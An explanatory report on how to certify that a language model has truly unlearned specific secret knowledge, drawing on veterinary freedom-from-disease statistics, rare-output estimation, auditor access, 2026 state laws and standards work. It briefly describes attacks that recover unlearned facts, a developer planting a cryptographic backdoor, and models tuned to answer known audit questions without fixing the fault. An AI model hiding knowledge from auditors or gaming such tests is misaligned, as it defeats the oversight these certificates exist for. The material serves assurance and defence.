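Veterinary authorities have long had to declare a country free from a disease without testing every animal. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require a perfect test and a survey of the whole population, neither of which is possible. Testers of language models also lack a perfect test and cannot try every input.

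The authorities instead choose a design prevalence, a hypothetical level of infection that their survey must be able to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, about a brain disease of sheep and goats, gives 10% as an example. If at least 10% of the population is infected, the survey has a better than 95% chance of finding a case. Even if it finds none, up to 10% of the population could still be infected.

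They also allow for test sensitivity, since a test can miss an infected herd. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, from the European Food Safety Authority, plans a survey for a virus of cattle with a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds, a sensitivity of 80% and 95% confidence. A randomly chosen herd then has a 0.035 × 0.8, or 2.8%, chance of testing positive. The number of clean herds needed is

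n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.028) = 105.5

which rounds up to the 106 herds in the report. This is the formula for zero leaks, rearranged and adjusted for a test that misses some cases.

The same method suits a laboratory that can list what it wants removed. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a list of N = 1,000 secret facts, of which d = 10 remain in the model after unlearning. The certifier picks n facts at random and attacks the model for each one, with a sensitivity of Se. A remaining fact has a probability of n/N of being on the test and Se of coming out if it is, so the chance of missing all ten is about

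(1 − n·Se/N)^d

This assumes that the test finds or misses each remaining fact independently. To be 95% confident of finding at least one, the formula must give 5% or less. With a sensitivity of 0.5, that takes about 518 facts. With a sensitivity of 0.1, even testing all 1,000 gives only 1 − 0.9^10, or 65% confidence. The table shows the number of facts to test, or the highest possible confidence where 95% is unattainable.

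| Facts remaining (d) | Sensitivity 1.0 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 | 117 | 582 |
| 10 | 259 | 518 | 65% at best |
| 1 | 950 | 50% at best | 10% at best |

The bottom row applies to the Corvane valve. If a single surviving fact would be a disaster, then however long the list is, the certifier's confidence cannot exceed the sensitivity of the test.

The bound also depends heavily on the independence assumption. If detections are independent and sensitivity is 0.5, testing all 1,000 facts should miss all ten survivors only about once in a thousand cases. But if the developer's unlearning method hides facts as a group, so that the attack finds either all of them or none with equal probability, the test misses all ten half the time, even though the average sensitivity is still 0.5. This is a realistic worry, since Deeb and Roger's attack worked by recovering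 withheld facts together.

Using several attacks can raise the sensitivity. Three attacks that each find 10% of the remaining facts would together find 27%, just enough for 95% confidence when ten facts remain, but only if the attacks fail for unrelated reasons, which three variations on one jailbreak probably would not.

Vets can also take fewer samples by testing where infection is most likely. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, on a disease of deer, gives an example in which some animals are five times as likely as others to be infected. To have a 40% chance of detection, a survey needs 17 samples if 80% of them come from the high-risk group, and 50 if only 10% do. A certifier might similarly concentrate on facts that appeared in many training documents. The reduction in samples depends on knowing the relative risk, which nobody has measured for unlearned facts.

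### Ninety-five per cent of what

A 95% confidence level means that testing would have a 95% chance of detecting the knowledge if it were present, not that there is a 95% chance the knowledge is gone. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* makes the same distinction for disease surveys, which can target either the chance of detecting a disease if it is present or the probability, given the results, that the population is free of it. That probability also depends on how likely the population was to be disease-free before testing.

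Suppose that either none of the 1,000 facts remain or exactly ten do, and that the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the two cases were equally likely before the test, finding none raises the probability that none remain to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. If experience suggests that the unlearning method works only one time in ten, the same result gives a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%.

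The starting probability that a model lacks the knowledge is a judgement, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree about it. Attackers have often recovered knowledge after approximate unlearning, so a certifier has reason to start low. A developer who never trained on the material, and can show the training data, has a much better case for starting high.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted facts

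All of these calculations require a figure for the test's sensitivity. The natural way to get one is the blind trial already suggested for red-teamers, which uses planted facts.

The results in *Leak@k* allow a rough calculation of this kind, although Reisizadeh and colleagues did not design them for it. Their original model had certainly been trained on the fictional authors, and the retrained model shows how often guessing succeeds. If a model either recalls a fact or guesses as well as the retrained model does, then

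sensitivity = (original − retrained) / (1 − retrained)

This is (0.288 − 0.169) / (1 − 0.169), or about 14%, for a single answer and about 70% for 128 answers. In the illustration with ten remaining facts, asking about all 1,000 facts once would give 79% confidence. Asking about each fact 128 times would give 95% confidence with 371 facts.

Those figures are probably too generous. Nothing had been done to hide facts in the original model, and a test that finds 70% of them there may find far fewer after unlearning. The veterinary formula also assumes that a model without the knowledge passes every question, but the retrained model appears to "leak" on most of them. A certifier would need to use questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as long serial numbers, or compare two rates.

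Comparing rates takes more trials. The example certificate for the valve allows attackers to succeed at most two percentage points more often than with the reference model. If both models give the right answer 10% of the time, the certifier needs about 1,200 independent trials on each to bring the 95% upper limit on the difference down to two points.

The measured sensitivity is uncertain. If a team recovers 50 of 100 planted facts, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is about 41%. Planning for 41% instead of 50% raises the number of facts to test from 518 to about 630. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, so the certifier can guarantee only 90% confidence in the combined result.

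A bigger concern is whether a test detects planted facts as often as real ones. The test for lumpy skin disease, for example, had a sensitivity of 83% in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75% to 80% in later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. At the Bulgarian figure, the planned survey of 106 herds would have given 89% confidence instead of the 95% the planners wanted. The gap in sensitivity may be much larger between facts that a certifier adds to a finished model and facts learned early in training, and no published study appears to have calibrated an absence test on both.

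### An attacker who chooses the question

The bound of 0.1% after 3,000 clean answers applies to prompts drawn from the same collection in the same way, but an attacker has no reason to draw prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the model state the valve's pressure. A random test of 3,000 prompts would miss it 99.7% of the time. Once somebody finds the prompt and posts it online, everyone who uses it gets the pressure every time.

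A larger sample does not fix this, because the leak rate in the bound depends on the collection of prompts as much as on the model. An attacker deliberately changes the collection, which changes the rate. The signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described is the extreme case.

A certifier could treat each whole attack as a random trial. In the example certificate, three red teams each spent three months on the model and failed. If those teams were a random sample of all the attackers the certificate is meant to cover, the 95% upper bound on the share of attackers who would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Getting the bound below 5% would require 59 teams, all of them failing. The teams would also not be a random sample, because the certifier hires whoever is available and has a clearance, and the most dangerous attackers do not volunteer. The three teams' failure is still useful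 evidence, but its strength depends on their skill and access.

Confidence bounds are therefore most useful for assessing the risk of accidental disclosure. They suit a privacy regulator who wants to know how often ordinary users will see someone's address, or an agency that lends a model to its own staff. In both cases, past queries are a reasonable guide to future ones.

### Leaks too rare to see

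A tester who has the weights and knows the secret can feed the model a question followed by "340 bar" and calculate the probability of that answer, even if it is one in a billion, without waiting for the model to produce it. However, each calculation covers only one wording, and a disclosure can be worded in many ways.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers all wordings of the answer to a given question by using importance sampling. The method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and multiplies each harmful answer by

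probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average estimates how often the original model would give such an answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while 500 clean answers from ordinary sampling give only an upper bound of 0.6%. An absence test based on this method would be uninformative if the unsafe version never stated the secret, because the estimate would then be zero however often the original model would state it.

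Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled a different question, which is how bad the worst of many future queries will be. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries rise in a regular way as the set grows. To make a forecast, they convert each probability p to a score,

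ψ = −log(−log p)

then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the queries. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set.

The researchers tested the forecasting method on Claude models, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method used for comparison had an average error of 2.4, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

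The paper's own method produced underestimates 34% of the time, which is dangerous in a certificate because it makes a model look safer than it is. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. The experiments did not cover attackers who adapt to the model or changes in the kind of queries it receives.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated how often a random input would make a tiny language model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per type of text to find the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

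Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for the bias this introduces, was the most accurate method. On the four-layer model, the better of its two versions was typically off by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for always giving the same best guess. Extrapolating from the model's activations, which doesn't require finding an input that triggers the token, was less accurate.

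They remain interested in extrapolation because some triggers are practically impossible to find. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate how often the code would appear by treating the output as random. A good estimate like this could reveal that a model can produce an output no red team has elicited.

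Their reported errors are lower than a certifier could expect, because they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a certifier would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The searching methods often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Such a zero shows only that the search failed, though a careless reader could take it as evidence that no trigger exists.

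Parulekar and Liu's alternative works on the activations and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, and each step is common enough to measure. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average than the older extrapolation method's, but individual estimates were more scattered. The older method tended to guess too high, so it scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

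All of this work on very rare outputs concerns a single output token from a small model whose input tokens are drawn independently. The 70-billion-parameter Llama in the Chandler project has 80 layers, and a real disclosure can take many forms. A certifier could use these methods today to look for warning signs, but not to calculate a number for a certificate.

### Who chooses the thresholds

A certifier can use statistics to calculate how many trials a threshold requires, but not to choose the threshold. Someone has to decide how many facts may remain, how often disclosure is tolerable, how much risk of a false certificate to accept, and which set of queries the certificate covers. Each choice involves weighing the harm from a leak against the expense of testing and the benefits lost by withholding a useful model.

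Animal health regulators make such choices openly. The guidance on chronic wasting disease allows the design prevalence to vary with the country, the species, the distance to known infection and the importance of catching an outbreak early. Classical scrapie is so hard to detect that freedom from it is difficult to demonstrate. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* reports that in 2013 the European Commission stopped recognising countries as "free" of scrapie and began recognising them as having a "negligible risk", because surveys could not support the stronger claim.

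Whoever is accountable for the harm should decide how much of the knowledge may remain in a neural network. In the United States, the Department of Energy already decides how to protect nuclear weapons information, so it is the obvious body to set the limit for that information. A data protection authority could set the limit for personal records, and a public health or biosecurity agency could set it for pathogens. A developer that wants to release the model has an interest in a loose limit, and a testing laboratory that depends on the developer's fees may share that interest.

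The limits would differ widely. A publisher might accept a model that can reproduce ten sentences out of a thousand, since the rest of the book remains worth buying. A weapons agency might not accept even one surviving fact. By the formula for the list of 1,000 facts, an agency with that limit that required 95% confidence would need to test at least 950 of the facts with a perfect test. It would have to reject any certificate based on a test with a sensitivity below 95%.

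## Independent review

Even if an agency sets a strict limit on how much of the target knowledge may remain in a model, it has to trust whoever measures it. A developer that tests its own model chooses the attacks, decides when to stop and picks which results to publish. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, a developer that runs 20 independent versions of the test on such a model has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can publish alone without falsifying anything.

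Even at an honest developer, the people who designed the removal method will tend to test it with the attacks they had in mind while designing it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found that developers mostly evaluated proprietary and unreleased models in-house and disclosed their methods and results selectively. When developers brought in outsiders, they generally gave them only black-box access, which let them send prompts and see outputs. A developer that knows what the outsiders will ask can change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

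### What a reviewer needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. White-box access, as they define it, includes the ability to train the model further. "De facto" white-box access lets reviewers run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table applies these categories to the tests an absence certificate would need.

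| Test | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts and random samples of prompts | Black-box |
| Attacks such as GCG that use the model's gradients | De facto white-box |
| Probes, and attacks that alter the activations | De facto white-box |
| Relearning attacks with full control of the training | De facto white-box |
| Searching the training data for the target knowledge | Outside-the-box |
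| Attacks designed around the removal method | De facto white-box and outside-the-box |

The reviewer can run all of these tests without taking away a copy of the weights, which partly answers the usual objection that deep access is a security risk. Casper and colleagues suggest giving reviewers access through a restricted software interface or in a secure room, backed by legal agreements. However, the reviewer should control the computer that runs the tests, since a dishonest developer could fake the outputs, and should check that the tested file's digital fingerprint matches the one in the certificate.

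*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because it is the minimum for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This argument works when the certificate claims only that a model on a company's own servers does not disclose something. It doesn't work for published weights, because people who download them can do everything in the table's first four rows. Black-box testing also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, so a reviewer might conclude that the weights lack knowledge when a filter is blocking it.

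Besides access to the model, reviewers, like red-teamers, need a description of the removal method and a copy of the model from before unlearning. They also need a reference model, the training records, and enough computing power and time to use all this. The example certificate for the Corvane valve allows attackers three months, so a reviewer who had only a week could not sign it.

The reviewer must be free to report a failure without the developer's permission. The reviewer could publish a commercial model's failure, but would have to report a classified model's failure to an authority that can block its release. Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditors' access and methods, so the report has to state both.

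*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the same problem for audits of whole companies and proposes AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit can support. An absence certificate could use a similar scale. At the lowest level, a reviewer would only check the developer's paperwork. Higher levels would require prompt attacks, then relearning attacks on the weights and a search of the training data. At the highest level, the reviewer would supervise the training. Only this level guards against a developer who plants a cryptographic backdoor.

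### When the questions are secret

Reviewers who test for classified knowledge must keep the test as secret as the knowledge, a difficulty that other AI auditors mostly avoid. For example, the question "Does the Corvane valve open at twice the pressure of the Delmar?" reveals the Corvane's opening pressure to anyone with a Delmar catalogue. Only people with the right clearance can write such questions or tell whether the model's answers are correct.

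Few people are likely to have both that clearance and the skill to attack a language model. An agency could train weapons specialists to attack models, get clearance for machine-learning specialists, or pair the two groups. In a pairing, the machine-learning specialists would design attacks using harmless facts, and the weapons specialists would run those attacks to test for the hazardous ones. The designers would then be less able to adapt their attacks, because they couldn't see which answers about the hazardous facts were nearly right.

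Nobody without a security clearance can replicate the result of a classified test. Łucki's team was able to check the early claims about the unlearning method RMU because that work was public. The nearest substitute is a second test by another cleared team, which writes its own questions and doesn't see the first team's results until it has finished.

Even the verdict can reveal sensitive information. If an agency announced that an already published model had failed a test for nuclear secrets, everyone who had downloaded the model would learn that it contained something worth extracting. The agency would have good reason to keep quiet, but then a missing certificate could mean either that the model had failed or that nobody had tested it.

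### Four ways to arrange the test

A government laboratory is the most natural reviewer for nuclear knowledge, because the weapons laboratories already have the documents, secure computers and experts. There is a partial precedent: in 2024 Anthropic disclosed that specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing its Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. Those tests examined what information people could get from a commercial model, and did not certify that its weights lacked any particular knowledge.

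Independence is the weak point. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore could in principle review one another's models, but they built Chandler together, so any of them reviewing it would be checking its own work. An office that funds a model and wants to use it shouldn't decide whether the model passes.

A private company with security-cleared staff can be independent of the agency that built the model, and several such companies could repeat one another's tests. The United States similarly already uses private laboratories, under government supervision, to test the security of commercial products for government use. But there would be few qualified companies and few customers, so a company might depend on one agency for most of its income. Each additional company would also increase the number of people and computers that hold the secrets.

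**Sealed test sets.** An authority could write the questions and answers before the developer begins unlearning and give them to a custodian. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, so that anyone who later saw the file could recalculate the hash and check that nobody had changed the questions. The authority would have to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording of a question about the valve could try every plausible pressure until the hashes matched.

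Sealing stops the developer from training the model to fail particular questions and stops the authority from making the test easier afterwards, but it doesn't show that the questions were good. If the developer can see the prompts during the first test, they are no longer secret, so a sealed set is safest on a machine that the reviewer controls.

**Surrogate tests on planted facts.** Before training, the developer could add harmless invented facts to the secret documents, such as the opening pressures of 500 valves that don't exist, and later unlearn them together with the real secrets. If the developer could show that the weights posed no other risk, uncleared researchers could try to extract the invented pressures from the model, publish the results and let others repeat the work. But the weights would still be restricted at that stage, so open testing would probably require a twin model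 that went through the same training and unlearning, with public documents and the invented facts in place of the secret documents.

Success on the invented facts may not carry over to the real ones. The Corvane's pressure can be worked out from the Delmar's, whereas an invented pressure is unconnected to anything else. A developer who knows which facts are planted can also take special care over them.

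These arrangements work better together. A cleared team could try to extract both the planted and the real facts from the real model, and check whether the results for the planted facts predict the results for the real ones. If they did across several models, outsiders would have a reason to give some weight to the surrogate tests they can repeat.

### Accreditation and government evaluators

Most industries rely on two international standards to decide whom to trust with a test. One of these, ISO/IEC 17025, requires testing laboratories to be impartial, employ competent people, keep adequate records and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. A laboratory that invents its own method has to validate it by showing that it is fit for its intended use. Blind trials with planted facts would be the obvious way to validate an absence test. Accredited laboratories also compare results with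 one another, and for an absence test they could each examine the same model with the same hidden facts.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. The certifier must not have designed the product, and the people who evaluate it must not also decide whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must also judge the product against published standards or similar documents. No standards body has published such a document for absent knowledge, so a certifier could not simply extend its existing accreditation to certify that a network lacks specific knowledge. A government agency could write its own requirements and have certifiers accredited against them.

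Accreditation would improve how a test is carried out more than its ability to detect hidden knowledge. If the best available attacks find half of the hidden facts, an accredited laboratory will also find about half of them, and will report the result properly.

Two government bodies already evaluate advanced models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Because CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, the Department of Energy would have to run any testing for Restricted Data or be closely involved in it. The UK AI Security Institute has the right sort of experience for an absence test, since it tests models with their developers' cooperation and contributed unpublished prompt attacks to Che and colleagues' study of unlearned models.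 But neither body is a regulator or issues certificates, and both depend largely on access that developers choose to give.

### The state laws of 2026

Illinois and California passed three laws on AI auditing in 2026. None of their audit provisions requires a test for absent knowledge.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, whose requirements include publishing and following a safety framework.

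The audit examines the company's conduct. If a developer promised in its framework to test an unlearned model in a certain way, the auditor would presumably check that it had done so, but the developer would have chosen the test. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. The audit provisions don't mention model weights or computing resources, so an auditor who wanted to run a relearning attack would have to argue that checking compliance required it. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets or national security.

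The Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" comes close to the recovery-cost claim. It includes expert-level help with making a nuclear or biological weapon, but excludes risk from information that people can get in substantially similar form from sources other than an AI model. A developer would therefore have to consider what is available elsewhere, as a certifier would for the valve. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, so the Act mostly doesn't apply to a weapons laboratory's own model.

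The developer must publish the audit report, but may redact it to protect trade secrets or national security. State officials can request the report, also with redactions, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. If a future audit did cover secret knowledge, the officials enforcing the law might never see those findings.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set out how auditors can be designated, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so one could propose an absence test, and the agency could consider whether that applicant was competent to run it. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation, and the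 agency must state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model.

An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law replaces the commission with working groups that help the agency identify standards. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework".

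The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they were given, which is close to what Casper and colleagues asked for. They must also explain the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy. For an absence test, that would mean disclosing its sensitivity and how they measured it.

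The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but there are none for certifying that a model lacks specific knowledge. The law also covers only audits of controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Since state law doesn't require a model to lack any knowledge, a company could probably sell tests for absent knowledge in California without registering.

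### Who pays, and who is liable

All three laws assume that the audited company may pay its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid payment that depends on the result, and Illinois also bars the two parties from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent the crudest kind of pressure, but an auditor may still worry that a company it fails will hire somebody else next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements as a separate problem and considers alternatives.

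Developers could instead pay a fee to the agency that wants the certificate, and the agency would assign the reviewer. This works for a commercial model. When a government builds the model, the agency is itself under review, so a different part of government should provide the money and appoint the reviewer. For example, the Department of Energy could set the limit for nuclear knowledge while another department chooses who measures the model's knowledge.

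Liability is less settled. Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The legislature dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

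That seems like the right way to treat absence certificates while the tests are so uncertain. If the early draft had become law, a developer could have used a weak certificate to protect itself, and would have had a reason to seek out the most lenient certifier.

The audit provisions of these laws do not specify who compensates victims if an auditor is wrong. California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the attorney general. In Illinois, the penalties apply to developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made in good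 faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that knowingly made a false claim that its model lacked the knowledge to make pathogens might well break that rule.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to have insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities, but no insurer can price the loss of a weapon design with much confidence, and compensation would not make the design secret again. A certification contract could still make the developer responsible for false records and the certifier responsible for departing from the agreed procedure. If both had met their obligations and somebody later invented a better attack, neither would be at fault, but the certifier would have to withdraw the certificate.

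### When a certificate should lapse

A fixed expiry date is useful mainly as a fallback. Certificates under the security standard Common Criteria normally last five years. That would be far too long here, since RMU's reported resistance to GCG lasted about six months. Even the one-year period in the example certificate might be too long.

A certificate's validity should depend more on events than on dates. A change to the weights should end it immediately. If somebody publishes a promising new attack, the certifier should suspend the certificate until a reviewer has tried the attack on the model. Leaks and better models also require a new review. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk, and an absence certificate needs this more than most audits do. Somebody also has to keep the certified weights, the sealed questions and a working copy of the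 test for as long as the certificate lasts, and pay for a cleared team to use them.

The effect of withdrawing a certificate depends on who has the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off the same day. An agency that lent the model to another office can ask for it back. If the developer published the weights, people will go on using their copies, and they will learn from the withdrawal that the knowledge may be recoverable. Reviewers of an open-weight model therefore have to consider, before they sign, the attacks that people may invent for as long as the knowledge needs to stay secret.

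## What standards bodies have done and why none has defined a test

No standards body has published a test for whether a neural network lacks particular knowledge, and a search of public catalogues and work programmes found no project to write one. The bodies have worked on related subjects, mostly the privacy of training data, and their papers give some clues about why none has defined such a test.

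### NIST

NIST, the American standards institute, has defined unlearning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The report lists unlearning among the defences against privacy attacks. It describes unlearning as a technique that lets users request the removal of their data from a trained model, and divides the methods into exact and approximate ones. The description includes no procedure for checking that the removal worked.

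NIST's online glossary entry for *machine unlearning* is broader. One of its examples is removing "unwanted capabilities or knowledge" from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses. But the entry defines unlearning as removing the influence of specific training data points, so a developer would have to know which documents the model learned the unwanted knowledge from. For the Corvane valve, these include a purchase order and a catalogue that nobody would think to classify.

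Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because they consider this specific to each application, so their report gives a certifier no threshold. An absence test could borrow a practice they recommend for checking a mathematical privacy guarantee. Testers insert canaries, which are artificial and easily recognised records, into the training data and measure how strongly they show up in the model's output. Canaries resemble the planted facts proposed for calibrating red teams, but testers use them to measure what a model leaks after ordinary training, without first trying to remove anything from the model.

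NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is closer to a biosecurity official's concerns because it offers voluntary guidelines for preventing deliberate misuse, including the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its seven objectives run from identifying the risk to disclosing how the developer manages it, and none is to show that knowledge is absent. They concern what a malicious person could do with the model, so a developer might make progress on them with filters and monitoring while the knowledge stays in the weights. The draft also covers only the additional risk that a model introduces, a comparison similar to the one behind the recovery-cost claim.

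### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles artificial intelligence, and SC 27 handles security and privacy.

SC 27's main project in this area is ISO/IEC 27091, *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection*, which gives organisations guidance on finding and treating privacy risks in AI systems. A summary by the security consultancy IsecT, *ISO/IEC 27091* (2025), outlines a late draft. The draft discusses attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training data, and generic controls such as limiting access and filtering inputs and outputs. IsecT complains that the draft does not adequately address what happens when people withdraw consent and insist that a developer delete data already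 used in training. A privacy regulator would most need a test in that situation. IsecT calls its own opinion "jaundiced", and the final text may differ from the draft. ISO/IEC registered the final text for formal approval in July 2026 and had not yet published it in October.

SC 42 is working on TS 25569, a project on de-identification, which means removing or disguising the details in a dataset that identify people. The project has narrowed over time. An early proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Privacy Preservation of training data for ML*, was for an international standard with "guidelines and requirements", and it listed people's inability to exercise their legal right to deletion among the problems to solve. The version that SC 42 put to a vote in October 2024, ISO/IEC's *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)* (2024), proposes only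 guidance and no longer lists that problem.

Both proposals state, in almost the same words, that unlearning techniques for removing data from a model exist but will be constrained by "incomplete knowledge on presence of specific data within the model". The papers belong to SC 42 and do not state an Indian position, although the Bureau of Indian Standards has posted both on its website and the proposed project leader works for the Indian company Infosys.

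De-identification can keep a patient's name out of a model, but it is little use for the valve, because the secret is the pressure itself. It also cannot remove data that a model has already learned.

The 24029 series is more relevant because it covers testing the neural network itself, but it tests for robustness, which means that the network keeps performing well when its inputs change. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint committee, lists a second part on formal methods and reports that SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to hold a ballot on a third part, on statistical methods. An absence test would need both kinds of method. However, a model that gives the Corvane's pressure correctly however someone words the question is very robust but should fail an absence test. A certifier could instead measure how robustly the model withholds the figure, but that would support only a claim of non-disclosure.

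ISO and IEC also have a standard on deleting personal data, ISO/IEC 27555. CEN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the European version of a new draft and gives guidelines for the policies an organisation should set up. The 2021 edition does not cover deletion mechanisms or their reliability. An organisation could follow it to decide when to delete someone's data and still have no way to tell whether a model retained information about them.

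SC 42's plans do not suggest it will fill the gap soon. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 61 active projects. The new areas it lists include "knowledge enhancement for pretrained models", which means adding knowledge, but none covers removing it. Another new area is the 42119 series on testing AI systems, which might one day include an absence test. The working group's immediate priority is an ontology, a structured vocabulary for software testing. The part of the series on testing machine-learning systems that stop learning after release has a three-year horizon, and the part on systems that keep learning is at least five years away.

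### ITU-T

ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its project X.scm-llm, *Security control methods for data of large language models* (2026), treats memorisation as one of the "internal defects" of language models. It aims to help developers and users identify threats such as data leakage and choose controls that make incidents less likely. Its published summary does not mention removing data from a trained model, or measuring how likely a leak still is with the controls in place.

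ITU-T's *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Life Cycle* (2025), or X.sg-GenAId, divides the AI data life cycle into seven stages. The last, data decommissioning, would be a natural place for a test, because an organisation that retires a dataset may want to know what its models still contain. It is unclear from the summary whether this stage covers model weights. If it covers only the stored dataset, an organisation could complete all seven stages and keep using a model that had memorised the data.

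### IEEE, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and TC260

A search found no unlearning project at any of these four bodies, though it cannot rule out unpublished work. The closest known work at each body is still far from a test that a model lacks specific knowledge.

The closest project at IEEE, the international engineering association, is P3417, which will specify how to use differential privacy when training a model on personal information. Differential privacy limits the influence of single records, so it protects records better than facts. Vassilev and colleagues cite several negative results from attempts to use it to hide properties shared by many records. They add that practitioners often choose weak settings. The 2020 US census release set ε, a privacy parameter, to 19.61, which allows the inclusion of one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million. IEEE's summary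 of P3417 mentions no upper limit on ε.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Its main projects include risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223. These include the secure disposal of whole models, but not the removal of specific knowledge from a model.

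China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has come closest to setting a numerical pass mark. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse. In an assessment, the model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more. Because this test measures refusal, a model that suppresses its knowledge would pass easily, and one that lacks the knowledge would fail if it tried to answer.

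The table gives the latest status found for each of the main documents.

| Document | Latest status found | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | Published March 2025 | – |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second public draft, January 2025 | None found |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Final draft, July 2026 | None found |
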